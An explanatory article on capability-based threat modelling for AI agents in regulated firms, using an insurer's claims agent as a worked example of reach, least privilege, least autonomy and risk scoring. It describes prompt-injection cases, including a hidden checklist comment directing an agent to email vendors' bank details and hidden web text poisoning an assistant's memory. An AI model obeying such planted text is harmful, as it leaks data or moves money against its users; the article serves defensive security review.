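# Capability-Based Threat Modelling for AI Agents in Regulated Organisations

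## AI agents, compromise and the two questions a security review can ask

Capability-based threat modelling is a way of reviewing the security of an AI agent, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human direction at each step. The reviewer assumes that an attacker already controls the agent, then works out what the attacker could make it do, how much harm that would cause, and what outside the model would stop it. Network engineers have long taken a similar approach, assuming that an attacker will eventually get hold of some machine or password and designing the network to limit the damage.

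A more familiar approach is to attack an agent repeatedly and count how many attacks succeed. Regulated organisations now have to decide how far to rely on each approach. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes how a global bank evaluated ten agent platforms, and notes that companies are buying such platforms faster than anyone can measure them.

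### How an agent works

A chatbot stops after answering, whereas an agent works in a loop, planning a step, acting, checking the result and adjusting until it finishes the task or needs human input. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, chooses a category and files the expense in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may find that it lacks the figure for the cap, ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive, and use the policy to continue.

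An AI agent has five parts. The *model* is a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The *instructions* are text in which the organisation sets out the agent's job and rules. *Tools* are functions the agent can call, such as reading a database, sending an email or making a payment. *Credentials* are the keys, tokens and passwords that other systems accept as proof that a request is authorised. *Memory* is what the agent stores in one session and reads in a later one.

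The model never accesses a database or a bank account directly. It writes a request to use a tool, and ordinary software around the model, called the harness, reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. A program that checks each request before the tool runs can therefore refuse a payment whatever the model has written. An *enforcement point* is a place outside the model where such a limit applies.

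Published accounts divide an agent into different parts. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a governance framework from Singapore's government technology agency, lists the model, instructions, tools and memory. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) writes the agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T the tools, E the environment in which they run, and P the authority available to the agent. The environment matters because a command that runs in a cloud container can usually use the keys stored there, even if nobody intended it to, so an agent that can run commands in the container can usually use them too. Goel calls this ambient authority. A *permission* is an access right that the organisation grants directly to the agent's identity. The agent's *reach* is everything it can bring about, directly or through people,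 programs and other agents, and is usually wider than its permissions.

Ali and colleagues put the loop into the notation of sequential decision-making. At step t the agent chooses an action

a_t = π(o_t, m_t; θ)

where o_t is what the agent has just observed, m_t is its memory, θ stands for the underlying model, and π is the rule that turns these into an action. A tool call then moves the outside world from state s_t to a new state s_{t+1}: a record changes, or money leaves an account. The bank in the study counts a system as agentic only if it changes the state of other systems in this way, so an error can spread into records and later decisions. The formula also shows where an outsider can get in. Nobody has to tamper with θ to alter the action, because anyone who can write into o_t or m_t already has some influence over a_t.

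### How text can redirect an agent

*Prompt injection* is text that an attacker places in material the agent reads, so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. It works because the organisation's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a retrieved document all reach the model as a single stream of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process (Shaw, 2026, *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*). Nothing in the architecture separates instructions from material to work on.

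Shaw illustrates this with a user who asks an agent to open a checklist for new vendors and confirm that each vendor is in the database. An attacker with access to the checklist, but not to the agent, has added a comment that human readers do not see. According to the comment, compliance has changed the workflow, and the next step is to pull every vendor's name and bank account from the database and email them to an outside address. A susceptible agent obeys and also completes the checklist, so the user notices nothing.

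David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. In SQL injection, a visitor types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. A parameterised query prevents this by keeping the command apart from the visitor's input, so the database can never run the input as a command. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far and has no separate place for data, which is why David C thinks a complete fix for prompt injection may never come. Developers can train models to resist injected text, or mark untrusted passages as data, and both lower the odds of a successful attack. But Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found that the most robust models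 they tested remain vulnerable.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real prompt injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of deception that fraudsters use on staff. In one attack, a friendly email following up on restructuring materials mentioned in passing that the recipient's assistant had full authorisation to process employee profiles. OpenAI says filters on incoming text usually miss such attacks because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie. Cruder attempts are already on the open web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes a page on which the security company Forcepoint found a complete PayPal transaction written out for any agent able to pay.

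The text can come from almost anywhere. OpenAI lists attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and forum posts among the sources for a browser agent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes direct injection, where the user types the malicious text, from indirect injection, where it arrives inside a document, web page or tool result. The brief also covers tampered tools and poisoned memory. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a Forcepoint demonstration of memory poisoning in which hidden text on a web page planted a fake travel provider in an assistant's long-term memory. The assistant recommended that provider when a user later asked for travel advice.

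A *compromised agent* is one whose choice of actions an attacker controls, by whatever route. Much of the analysis also applies when there is no attacker, because an agent that misreads a request or pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted calls the same tools with the same credentials. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that if stored passwords and keys never enter the environment where the agent runs, they cannot leak from it through a user's carelessness, a model's unexpected workaround or an intrusion.

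### Threat models and the word "capability"

A threat model states who might attack a system, what they want, what they can and cannot do, and what the defender controls. In Shaw's threat model, the adversary can put any text into an email, file or database cell that the agent will read, but cannot see or change the user's request, the instructions, the model or the defences. The adversary wants the agent to make a harmful tool call while the user's task appears to finish normally. The defender can place checks between a proposed tool call and its execution but cannot retrain the model. Shaw also lists what the analysis leaves out, including malicious users, groups of agents, tampered tools and attacks through memory, so a verdict of "secure" applies only within those limits.

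A capability-based review assumes that the attacker now chooses every tool call, so it doesn't consider how the attacker gained control or how skilled they are. Its remaining assumptions are about the agent's environment. Shaw assumes that the tools are correct and that the checks around the model run as they should, and Goel assumes that the underlying machines and services work as designed. A reviewer who relies on the same assumptions has to write them down, since any claim about what the attacker could *not* do depends on them.

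The word "capability" is ambiguous because three professions use it differently. AI researchers usually mean a model's skill, and the bank's evaluation used this sense. A panel watched vendors' demonstrations and scored each platform from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions, including planning, memory and tool use. The nine scores were so closely correlated (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.98) that Ali and colleagues suspect the panel was partly rating the quality of the presentation. Even a perfect score for tool use would mean only that the platform picks the right tool and recovers when one fails. It would not measure whether the tool can send money to a stranger. The benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), which covers 19 models, also showed that greater capability in this sense does not by itself make a model robust to indirect injection.

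In computer security, a capability is a token that names a resource and gives whoever holds it the right to use that resource. Some defences for agents use related ideas. Goel discusses access tokens that carry no more than the user's own rights, and Shaw tests a "capability router" that shows the agent only the tools the user's request calls for.

Khoo and colleagues define a *capability* as an action that the deployed agent can carry out with its tools and credentials, which is the useful meaning for a security review. They prefer a list of actions to a list of tools because several search tools may do the same job, while a single connector to the code-hosting service GitHub lets an agent read proposed changes and commit code. Lay readers also find actions easier to understand. Their catalogue includes business transactions and official communication, which any insurer or bank would recognise.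 It also includes planning, which is closer to a skill. A security review can set planning aside because a plan changes nothing until an action follows. In network settings, Anthropic's engineers came to regard each entry on a list of permitted web addresses as a grant of capability, because the entry opens up every function available at that address.

### Two questions for the reviewer

A reviewer can ask how often the defences catch an attack (the detection question) or what the agent could do if they caught none (the reach question).

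An organisation can answer the detection question by testing. The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts in a test that made the agent do what the attacker wanted. *Detection accuracy* is how well a filter, monitor or model distinguishes attacks from ordinary input, measured by its rates of missed attacks and false alarms. An organisation can use these figures to choose between two models, set a filter's threshold, or notice that an update has worsened the results. The figures apply to the attacks in the test and may not hold for others that attackers try.

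A reviewer can answer the reach question without running attacks, by going through the agent's tools, credentials, limits and connected systems to find the *worst-case action*, the most harmful action or sequence of actions that a compromised agent could complete. The *blast radius* is the extent of systems, data and money that one compromise could affect. These findings help the organisation decide whether to deploy the agent, which tools to remove, where to cap payments and which steps need a person. They also show where the organisation has departed from *least privilege*, the rule that an identity gets only the permissions its task needs. David C defines the impact of an injection as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools, and adds that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model. A low attack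 success rate is not enough to decide whether the job suits one, because it does not measure the size of the loss.

Anthropic also splits risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It says better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grows as agents gain access. The two need separate treatment because attackers can keep trying. If they make n attempts, each succeeds with probability p, and no single success causes a loss greater than L, the expected loss is at most n × p × L. Better detection lowers p and tighter limits lower L, but the attacker chooses n, and emails cost almost nothing to send. If p is one in a thousand and the attempts are independent, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

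Employers already think this way about people. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and will sometimes believe a customer's false story. The worker's employer trains its staff, but also uses software to cap the refunds any one customer can receive.

The reach question also has a weakness, because its answer is the same whether an attack is likely every week or almost inconceivable. A manager who looked only at worst cases would reject most useful agents and, by the same standard, many employees. Anthropic stresses that organisations lose more and more by holding agents back. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that fixed limits alone can balance security against usefulness, and suggests adding classifiers that flag attacks. Both objections are sound reasons to ask the detection question too, but they don't justify dropping the reach question. In the Forum's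 example, an injection that does little to an agent with narrow permissions could lead to stolen data if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials.

### What "regulated" means

A regulated organisation here means one that must show its controls to a supervisor or auditor, keep records and name the people responsible. Banks, insurers and hospitals are typical examples. Ali and colleagues note that such institutions have obligations on model risk, auditability and accountability that no public benchmark addresses.

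Agents make those obligations harder to meet. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from four other countries, gives the example of several agents that jointly approve a payment in error. The organisation struggles to establish which component caused the error, who is accountable for it and whether the organisation complied with its duties, because the logs are fragmented and the agents' reasoning is opaque.

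An auditor can check a payment cap by reading the configuration and trying to exceed the cap. A detection rate is harder to use as evidence, because it depends on which attacks the testers thought of and may change with the next version of the model. A regulated organisation therefore has a practical reason to record its answer to the reach question in a *capability register*, an auditable list of what a deployed agent can do, what limits apply and who is responsible.

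### An example: the claims agent

Imagine a health insurer that uses an AI agent to handle claims. A policyholder writes in with, say, a physiotherapist's invoice attached. The agent reads the message and the invoice, looks up the policy, decides whether it covers the treatment, approves the payment and writes back. The claims agent can

- read the emails and attachments that claimants send;
- read the records of 400,000 policyholders;
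- change the bank details for payouts;
- approve payments of up to €2,000 each without a human, at most 300 an hour;
- send email to any address.

The insurer had an everyday reason for each of these. Policyholders change banks, small claims arrive in large numbers, and the agent often has to write to clinics the insurer has never dealt with.

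## Theory: working out what a compromised agent could reach

The insurer's list covers what the claims agent can do directly. The agent can also email a colleague who then changes a record, or leave a note that another program acts on, and its reach includes those indirect effects. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied how to work out a program's reach from its permissions. Much of what they found applies to AI agents without change, because they usually assumed that a program might do anything the rules allow.

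### Least privilege and indirect access

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) argued for least privilege because it limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens an investigation, since fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

Least privilege was one of eight design principles in the article. Another, separation of privilege, requires two keys for an action, held by different people or programs, so that deceiving one of them is not enough to carry it out. An insurer that followed this principle would not let the claims agent both change a policyholder's bank details and approve a payment to the new account.

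Saltzer and Schroeder also explained why a list of current permissions doesn't show everything a user could reach. To find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever open file X, a reviewer has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can edit the list of people with access, whether O'Hara can change who may edit that list, and so on. Similarly, an agent that cannot open the payroll but can edit staff roles could give itself access.

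### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a "nearly true" case from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers ran a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the billing records. A customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

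The customer had no permission to access the billing file, and the compiler's code had been correct when its programmers wrote it. But the compiler acted for both the customer and Tymshare, and it had no way to specify whose authority it was using for which file. The claims agent has the same problem. A claimant can give it somebody else's policy number and ask it to change the bank details, and the agent can do so because its own permission covers all 400,000 policyholders.

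Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred access tokens, which security engineers call capabilities. The customer would give the compiler a token for the output file, and the compiler would have its own token for the statistics file but none for the billing file.

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* illustrates the same contrast with two Unix commands that can copy a file. The command *cp* receives two file names as text, so it needs access to every file the user might name. The command *cat*, used with redirection, receives two files that the user's shell has already opened, so it needs no other file access. A tool's design therefore determines the minimum permissions it needs. The claims agent's tool needs access to every policy if it accepts any policy number, but only to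 one policyholder's record if the harness opens that record for the length of the claim.

Hardy's compiler misused its authority only because it had no way to specify which authority to use for each operation. A compromised agent will use whichever authority suits the attacker, so tokens limit the damage only if the agent never receives the ones it doesn't need.

### Permission, reach and safe over-estimates

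Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, distinguishes permission from authority, and authority corresponds to reach. In his example, Alice has permission to write to a password file and Bob has permission to talk to Alice. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks her to, Bob can change the file without permission to write to it. Bob's reach therefore depends on how Alice behaves as well as on how permissions are arranged. Miller finds it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege meant least permission or least authority, and says the difference is enormous.

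Calculating exact reach is intractable, in Miller's view, because it depends on what every program along the way will do. Upper bounds are easier to find, and Miller orders them like this:

actual reach ⊆ behaviour-based bound ⊆ topology-based bound

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. The topology-based bound uses only the map of who can contact or change what, and assumes that everyone on the map does anything they can. The behaviour-based bound also relies on some known behaviour, such as a payment service refusing amounts over €2,000. If a target is outside either bound, the agent cannot reach it. If it is inside both, the agent may or may not be able to reach it, so Miller and Shapiro describe the answer as a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Miller classifies checking current permissions as trivial but unsafe, because it can give a "no"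 when an indirect route exists.

The topology-based bound is often too loose to be useful. The claims agent can email anyone in the company, including the administrators of every system. If each recipient might follow any instruction in the email, the agent's reach is the whole company. To tighten the bound, a reviewer has to assume that some people or components will behave as intended, and choosing which ones is probably the most important judgement in the review. The reviewer can't rely on the agent, because the review assumes that an attacker controls it, but can rely on an enforcement point that someone has tested. Staff are harder to judge, since a convincing message from an internal system will fool some of them. A cautious reviewer would count on staff to refuse a request only where two of them have to approve it independently.

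An analysis that considers what programs do can also support designs that an analysis of permissions alone would reject. Some researchers had concluded that nobody can withdraw access in a system built on access tokens, because a token gives its holder permanent access. Miller's answer is a small intermediary program called the caretaker. Alice gives Bob a token for the caretaker, which passes on his requests until she switches it off. This limit comes from the caretaker's behaviour, so the permissions alone don't show it. Most enforcement points around an agent similarly limit access through their behaviour.

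### Why no general method can decide whether a right leaks

In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether an algorithm could answer the O'Hara question for every possible system. They described a system by an access matrix, a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. Each cell contains rights such as *read*, *write* or *own*. A fixed set of commands changes the table. For example, one command might let Sam enter *read* in Joe's cell for a file that Sam owns. Other commands can create or destroy rows and columns.

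A right leaks when some command adds it to a table cell that did not already contain it. Such leaks are often harmless, as when Sam deliberately shares a file. So before running the test, the reviewer removes from the table the people and programs that can be relied on not to pass the right along, but must keep any agent that reads text from strangers.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether a given right can leak. Their proof makes the table imitate a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each row stands for one square of the tape, and *own* links each square to the next. A right in the cell where a square's row and column meet records the symbol written there, and another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each move of the machine becomes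 a command, and creating a new row extends the tape. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can predict this for every Turing machine, so none can decide in every case whether a right can leak.

The theorem covers all systems at once, and Miller notes that people often misread it to mean that no system can ever be analysed. According to Miller, it shows that designing rules with an undecidable outcome is "depressingly easy". O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results* records that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in the same year for which the answer can be computed in time proportional to the system's size.

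Harrison and colleagues advised designers to study restricted cases. They gave an algorithm for systems in which every command makes a single change, although they thought such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found a faulty assumption in a proof about how hard this case is. The question is also decidable for systems without commands that create new rows or columns, because the table has only finitely many possible states, but the calculation can still be very slow in the worst case.

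An organisation writes the rules for its own agents, so it can limit itself to systems it can analyse. The table stays a fixed size if an agent cannot create accounts, start other agents or grant rights. An agent that can start new agents and pass credentials to them is much closer to the hard case, so a reviewer has good reason to treat those abilities as dangerous before considering what else the agent can do.

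### Following the information

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) chose restrictions that make security easy to decide. Every file, program and user has a security class, and A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. In one example, the classes are sets of labels drawn from *medical*, *financial* and *criminal*, and information may move only to a place that has all of its labels. A medical record can go into a file labelled medical and financial, but not into one labelled financial alone. When a program combines two inputs, the result has the labels of both, which Denning calls the join of the two classes. The classes form a lattice, meaning that any two of them have a lowest class above both and a highest class below both.

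The flow relation is transitive, so if A → B and B → C, then A → C. A sequence of operations is therefore secure if each operation in it is secure, and nobody has to examine the sequences themselves.

A language model can mix anything in its input into its output, so it is safest to assume that whatever an agent writes has the labels of everything it has read. The claims agent reads medical invoices and bank details, and an arbitrary email address has no labels, so Denning's rule would forbid the agent from emailing it. The rule would also forbid a legitimate letter to a new clinic. The insurer would need an exception, perhaps a program that releases messages only to clinics on an official register, and the reviewer could then concentrate on that program.

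Labels can also record how much the insurer trusts a piece of text, and a rule can require that text from strangers not influence a change of bank details. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) gave the first formal definition of a program free from confused-deputy attacks and related it to flow rules of this kind.

Information can flow even when no message is sent. If a program sends a reminder only to patients with a certain illness, anyone who knows the rule learns something from the absence of a reminder. Denning's model covers this case but not covert channels, such as signals that a program sends by slowing the computer down.

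### Attack graphs

An attack graph maps the steps of an intrusion. In a common form, each node is something the attacker has gained, and each edge is an action that becomes possible once certain preconditions hold. For the claims agent, the first edge runs from "can send an email" to "controls the agent's tool calls", on the precondition that the agent reads attachments. The attacker can then put a new account number on a stranger's policy and approve a payment. This theft needs both steps, so the insurer could stop it by blocking either one. But an attacker who already has a policy can have false claims approved without changing the account number. A reviewer who missed that route might block only account changes, which would leave it open.

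*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) cites two early papers on attack graphs, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik (2002) and Sheyner and colleagues (2002). Each edge in their graphs requires an explicit precondition and a change of state. Parisel's graph for AI agents is deliberately looser. It connects two agents when one might influence the other, whether or not anyone has found a working attack.

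### Parisel's theory of least autonomy

Parisel thinks least privilege falls short for AI agents because it is applied to permissions one at a time, while agents combine them. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still approve access for others, and an agent with narrow permissions may influence one with wide permissions. Parisel's design rule, least autonomy, limits what an agent can do by combining its permissions with those of the agents it can influence. A reviewer applies the rule to a written description of the organisation, so it complements systems that enforce limits while the agent runs.

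The reviewer first draws the organisation's resources as a tree. The whole organisation is the root, at depth 0, with departments below it and individual files, queues and accounts at the ends of the branches. For two different resources u and v, let D be the depth of their lowest common ancestor, the smallest unit that contains both. Their structural distance is

ultra(u, v) = 2^-(2D+1)

and a resource is at distance 0 from itself. Two resources that share only the root are 1/2 apart. Each further level they share divides the distance by four.

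The second component is a sensitivity multiplier, F, which ranges from 1 to 2. The reviewer labels each point in the tree according to whether confidentiality or integrity matters there, and whether the point concerns approving access or using it. Labels accumulate from the root downwards, so a file inherits the sensitivity of its department. An ordinary resource gets 1.00. Where either confidentiality or integrity matters, an approval point gets 1.35 and a point of direct access gets 1.75. Direct access where both matter gets 2.00. For a pair of resources, F is the higher of the two values.

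Multiplying the two gives what Parisel calls the compositional blast radius:

d = F × ultra(u, v)

The name is slightly misleading, because d measures how far apart two actions are in the organisation and not the extent of the damage.

| Smallest unit that contains both resources | D | ultra | d when F = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole organisation | 0 | 1/2 | 0.875 |
| A department | 1 | 1/8 | about 0.219 |
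| A team in the department | 2 | 1/32 | about 0.055 |
| A group in the team | 3 | 1/128 | about 0.014 |

The reviewer next builds the influence graph, in which the nodes are agents. An arrow runs from agent U to agent V if two conditions hold. First, U can write to something V reads, or the two agents can message each other directly. Parisel treats every direct channel as two-way, since an agent that only delegates a task still reads the reply, which may contain an injection. Second, the influence of U on V is at least θ, a threshold the organisation sets as a matter of policy. To measure influence through a shared resource, the reviewer calculates d for every pair of one thing U can write and one thing V can read, and takes the highest value. For a direct channel, the reviewer compares all the actions of both agents.

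An agent's *effective autonomy* is the set of its own actions and the actions of every agent it can reach by following arrows. A separate limit, τ, caps the distance between any two actions in that set.

The last step is the collusion test, which examines pairs of agents and fails a pair in any of three situations:

- U can approve V's access to something, and U can also influence V.
- U can approve V's access, and V can influence U, so V can manipulate the decision on its own request.
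- U can influence V, and their combined reach covers two areas that policy requires the organisation to keep apart.

A system satisfies least autonomy if every agent stays within τ, policy permits every arrow, and no pair fails the collusion test. Parisel's example has ten agents in an imaginary company, with θ = 0.21875 and τ = 0.5. Two agents exceed τ. Four others stay well within it, and a reviewer who examined them separately would find nothing wrong, but they form two pairs that fail the collusion test. In one of these pairs, an agent trying to get a release approved writes the review evidence that the approving agent reads.

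### A worked example: the claims agent and the treasury agent

Suppose the insurer also has a treasury agent. It reads the claims agent's notes to see which payments are due, and it reads the balance of a treasury account. The notes belong to the claims department and the account to the treasury department.

The claims agent writes the notes, and the treasury agent reads them. Among the things the claims agent writes and the treasury agent reads, the notes and the account are the farthest apart. Their lowest common ancestor is the whole company, so D = 0 and ultra = 1/2. The account is a point of direct access where integrity matters, so F = 1.75.

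d = 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875

If the insurer has set θ at 0.5, the graph gets an arrow from the claims agent to the treasury agent. The claims agent's effective autonomy now includes everything the treasury agent can do, although its own permissions haven't changed. If τ is also 0.5, the claims agent exceeds it. If a note marked "approved" also releases money from the account, the claims agent can both approve the treasury agent's access and influence that agent, so the pair fails the collusion test.

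If the account belonged to the claims department, D would be 1 and d would be 1.75 × 1/8, or 0.21875. The arrow would disappear, even though an attacker could still plant the same text in the same notes. With Parisel's own threshold of 0.21875, the arrow would remain, because d equals the threshold.

Oddly, setting θ at 0.5 also stops the sensitivity multiplier from affecting the rule's result. Resources in different departments are always at least 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 apart, and resources in the same department are never more than 2 × 1/8 = 0.25 apart, so the result depends only on whether the influence crosses a departmental boundary. Parisel chose the range of F so that sensitivity would refine the distances without overturning the hierarchy. As a result, a canteen menu and a press calendar in two departments score twice as high as the most sensitive pair of records inside one department.

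### What the number leaves out

Parisel states that d measures structural span, not the severity of an operation. Reading a file and deleting it happen at the same point in the tree, so the distance between the two actions is zero. The labels cover confidentiality and integrity, but not availability, physical safety or financial loss. The model also does not represent time or conditional approvals.

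Because d does not measure severity, it can seriously understate the danger from the claims agent. If compromised, this agent could use its existing permissions to redirect payouts to an attacker and approve 300 payments of €2,000 in an hour, a loss of €600,000. Yet d cannot exceed 0.25 if the bank details and the payment queue both belong to the claims department. A reviewer who ranked dangers by d alone would put this one below a trivial one, such as a note about the canteen. Reviewers therefore also need the expert scoring schemes that rate severity.

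The graph can also omit a route that an attacker could use. Suppose a reporting agent reads the claims notes and writes a summary in the treasury department, and the treasury agent reads only the summary. The claims agent influences the reporting agent only within the claims department, and the reporting agent influences the treasury agent only within the treasury department. Both influences fall below 0.5, so the graph has no arrows. Yet an attacker's text could pass from an invoice into the notes, then into the summary, and then to the treasury agent. The reporting agent would exceed τ if the notes were sensitive, because it works in two departments, but the claims agent's effective autonomy would not include the treasury account.

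In Miller's terms, a graph with a high θ is not a safe over-estimate of reach, because an agent may be able to reach something that the graph shows as out of reach. Setting θ to 0 fixes this particular problem by keeping an arrow for every meeting between agents. The reviewer could then use d to decide which arrows to examine first. Parisel says the model may over- or under-estimate risk, and leaves testing both thresholds to future work. So far the theory is supported only by its own illustrative example, and no organisation's records show whether a high d is associated with real losses.

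### Are there too many chains to check?

A common objection to reach analysis is that an agent can combine its actions in more ways than anyone could list. An agent with 20 actions has about ten trillion possible sequences of ten steps, and interactions with other agents, staff and outside services add more.

A reviewer can over-estimate what an attacker could reach by writing down what the attacker controls at the start, adding everything those things make possible, and repeating until a round adds nothing new. With 200 resources and actions on the map, this takes at most 200 rounds. The order of the steps does not matter as long as gaining one thing never takes another away. Harrison and colleagues relied on a similar property for their restricted systems, in which commands can test whether a right is present but not whether it is absent. In real systems, gaining one thing sometimes does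 take another away. For example, an attacker who closes an account can no longer pay from it. Ignoring such conflicts can only make the estimate larger, so a finding that the attacker cannot reach something remains reliable.

Parisel's calculation also avoids checking every sequence of actions, because it compares actions in pairs and then follows arrows between agents. For 50 agents with 40 actions each, that takes fewer than four million comparisons, which a laptop can do quickly. Denning's result about transitive flows similarly removes the need to check every sequence of information flows.

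The over-estimate causes false alarms. Miller warns that the loosest bound rejects many acceptable arrangements. A reviewer can respond by adding verified behaviour, one enforcement point at a time, until the remaining "maybes" are few enough to investigate. This is usually sufficient for approving a deployment, because the insurer needs to know that a claimant's email can't drain the treasury account, or else which control to add, but doesn't need to know the exact route.

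A more serious weakness is that the estimate is only as complete as the map. A forgotten credential in a cloud container, an example of what Goel calls ambient authority, adds routes that calculations on the old map will miss. Parisel lists this dependence among the theory's limitations, since the reviewer has to supply an accurate tree, catalogue of actions, set of labels and list of approval rules. An undocumented connection between the claims notes and the treasury would make an otherwise reliable "no" wrong.

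## Expert frameworks: turning capabilities into a risk rating

Once a reviewer has worked out what the claims agent could reach, the insurer still has to decide how serious that is and which controls to require. Several organisations have published methods for this. Some produce a score or a list of risks, while others forbid certain combinations of capabilities. Security engineers also use methods that start from known attacks. All of these methods depend heavily on the reviewer's judgement, and two reviewers with the same facts can reach quite different ratings.

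### The Cloud Security Alliance's score

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) starts from the worst that could happen if an AI system made a mistake or somebody misused it. The idea comes from industrial security, where engineers assess the consequences of a failure because attackers' methods change while the possible damage stays much the same. The reviewer scores four factors and multiplies them:

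risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

- *Criticality* is how much the organisation depends on the system. Systems that control payments or access get a higher score.
- *Autonomy* is how far the system can act without approval. Actions within rate limits or similar bounds get a middle score.
- *Permission* covers what the system can read, change, run or delegate.
- *Impact* is the greatest plausible harm from a single bad event, including stolen data, disabled systems, bad decisions on a large scale and lasting damage to shared knowledge.

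The published text describes a five-point scale, but its scoring table runs from 1 (low) to 3 (high). It also scores an agent that can change access rules in a live system as 3, 2, 3, 3 and gives the product as 48, when it is 54. No four whole numbers from 1 to 3 multiply to 48, but scores on a five-point scale can (3 × 4 × 2 × 2, for example), so the figure may be left over from an earlier draft. An organisation using the method should record which scale it chose, because the maximum rating is 81 on the three-point scale and 625 on the five-point scale.

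The claims agent also scores 3, 2, 3, 3. Its criticality is high because it handles payments the insurer owes its policyholders. Autonomy is medium because the agent acts alone but within its payment limits. Permission is high because it can read every policyholder's record and change bank details. Impact is high because an attacker could take €600,000 in an hour or email out many medical records.

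Suppose the insurer tightens the limits. The harness now opens only the record that belongs to the claim, a separate team handles changes to bank details, and the agent can email only registered clinics and the policyholder's address on file. The payment service caps the agent's payments at €100,000 a day. Permission and impact each fall to 2, which lowers the total to 24.

| System | Criticality | Autonomy | Permission | Impact | Total |
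|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims agent now | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 54 |
| Claims agent with tighter limits | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 24 |
| Agent that searches old medical files | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 24 |

The last row is an imaginary file-search agent. The insurer could manage without it for a week, but one failure could disclose thousands of medical histories. It has the same total as the improved claims agent but needs different work. The insurer should limit how many records the file-search agent can release at once, and make sure staff can take over from the claims agent if they have to switch it off. The Cloud Security Alliance recognises this problem and advises reviewers to keep the four separate scores and the reasons for them.

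The total is also a poor measure of how much the limits achieved. They cut the payments an attacker could approve in a day from €14.4 million to €100,000, a factor of 144, while the score fell by a factor of 2.25. If the insurer had set the daily cap at €1 million, a reviewer might well have given the same four scores, and therefore the same total, even though the possible loss would have been ten times larger.

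The factors also overlap, so one control can reduce the total more than once. For example, a reviewer may lower both the autonomy and permission scores because tools have narrow permissions, then lower the impact score because less can go wrong.

The method ends by rating the system as low, medium or high risk. A low-risk system needs a basic set of controls from the Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue, while a high-risk one needs nearly all of the more than 240. But the text gives no cut-off scores, so the insurer can't tell whether 24 is medium or high. The examples don't resolve this, because a shop's support agent that issues refunds is rated medium, yet the Alliance expects many uses in finance and healthcare to be high. The insurer has to choose its own cut-offs, preferably before anyone scores an agent they want to launch.

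### GovTech Singapore's risk register

Khoo and colleagues give the reviewer a list of risks with suggested controls. Their Agentic Risk and Capability framework traces each risk to an *element*, which is a part of the agent (such as its memory), a feature of the surrounding design (such as access controls) or a capability. They sort capabilities into three groups:

- Cognitive capabilities are planning, delegating to other agents and choosing tools.
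- Interaction capabilities include conversation, official communication, business transactions, internet search and operating a computer through its screen.
- Operational capabilities are running code, managing files and data, and managing systems.

The claims agent's capabilities include official communication, business transactions, file and data management, and more ordinary skills such as conversation. It can't run code or search the internet, so the reviewer can skip the risks of those capabilities.

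Khoo and colleagues also argue that controls written for individual tools would soon be out of date. If the insurer changed payment suppliers, the entry for business transactions would still apply. But the insurer would have to check the new tool, because one supplier's payment service may enforce a daily cap that another's lacks, even though both fall under the same capability.

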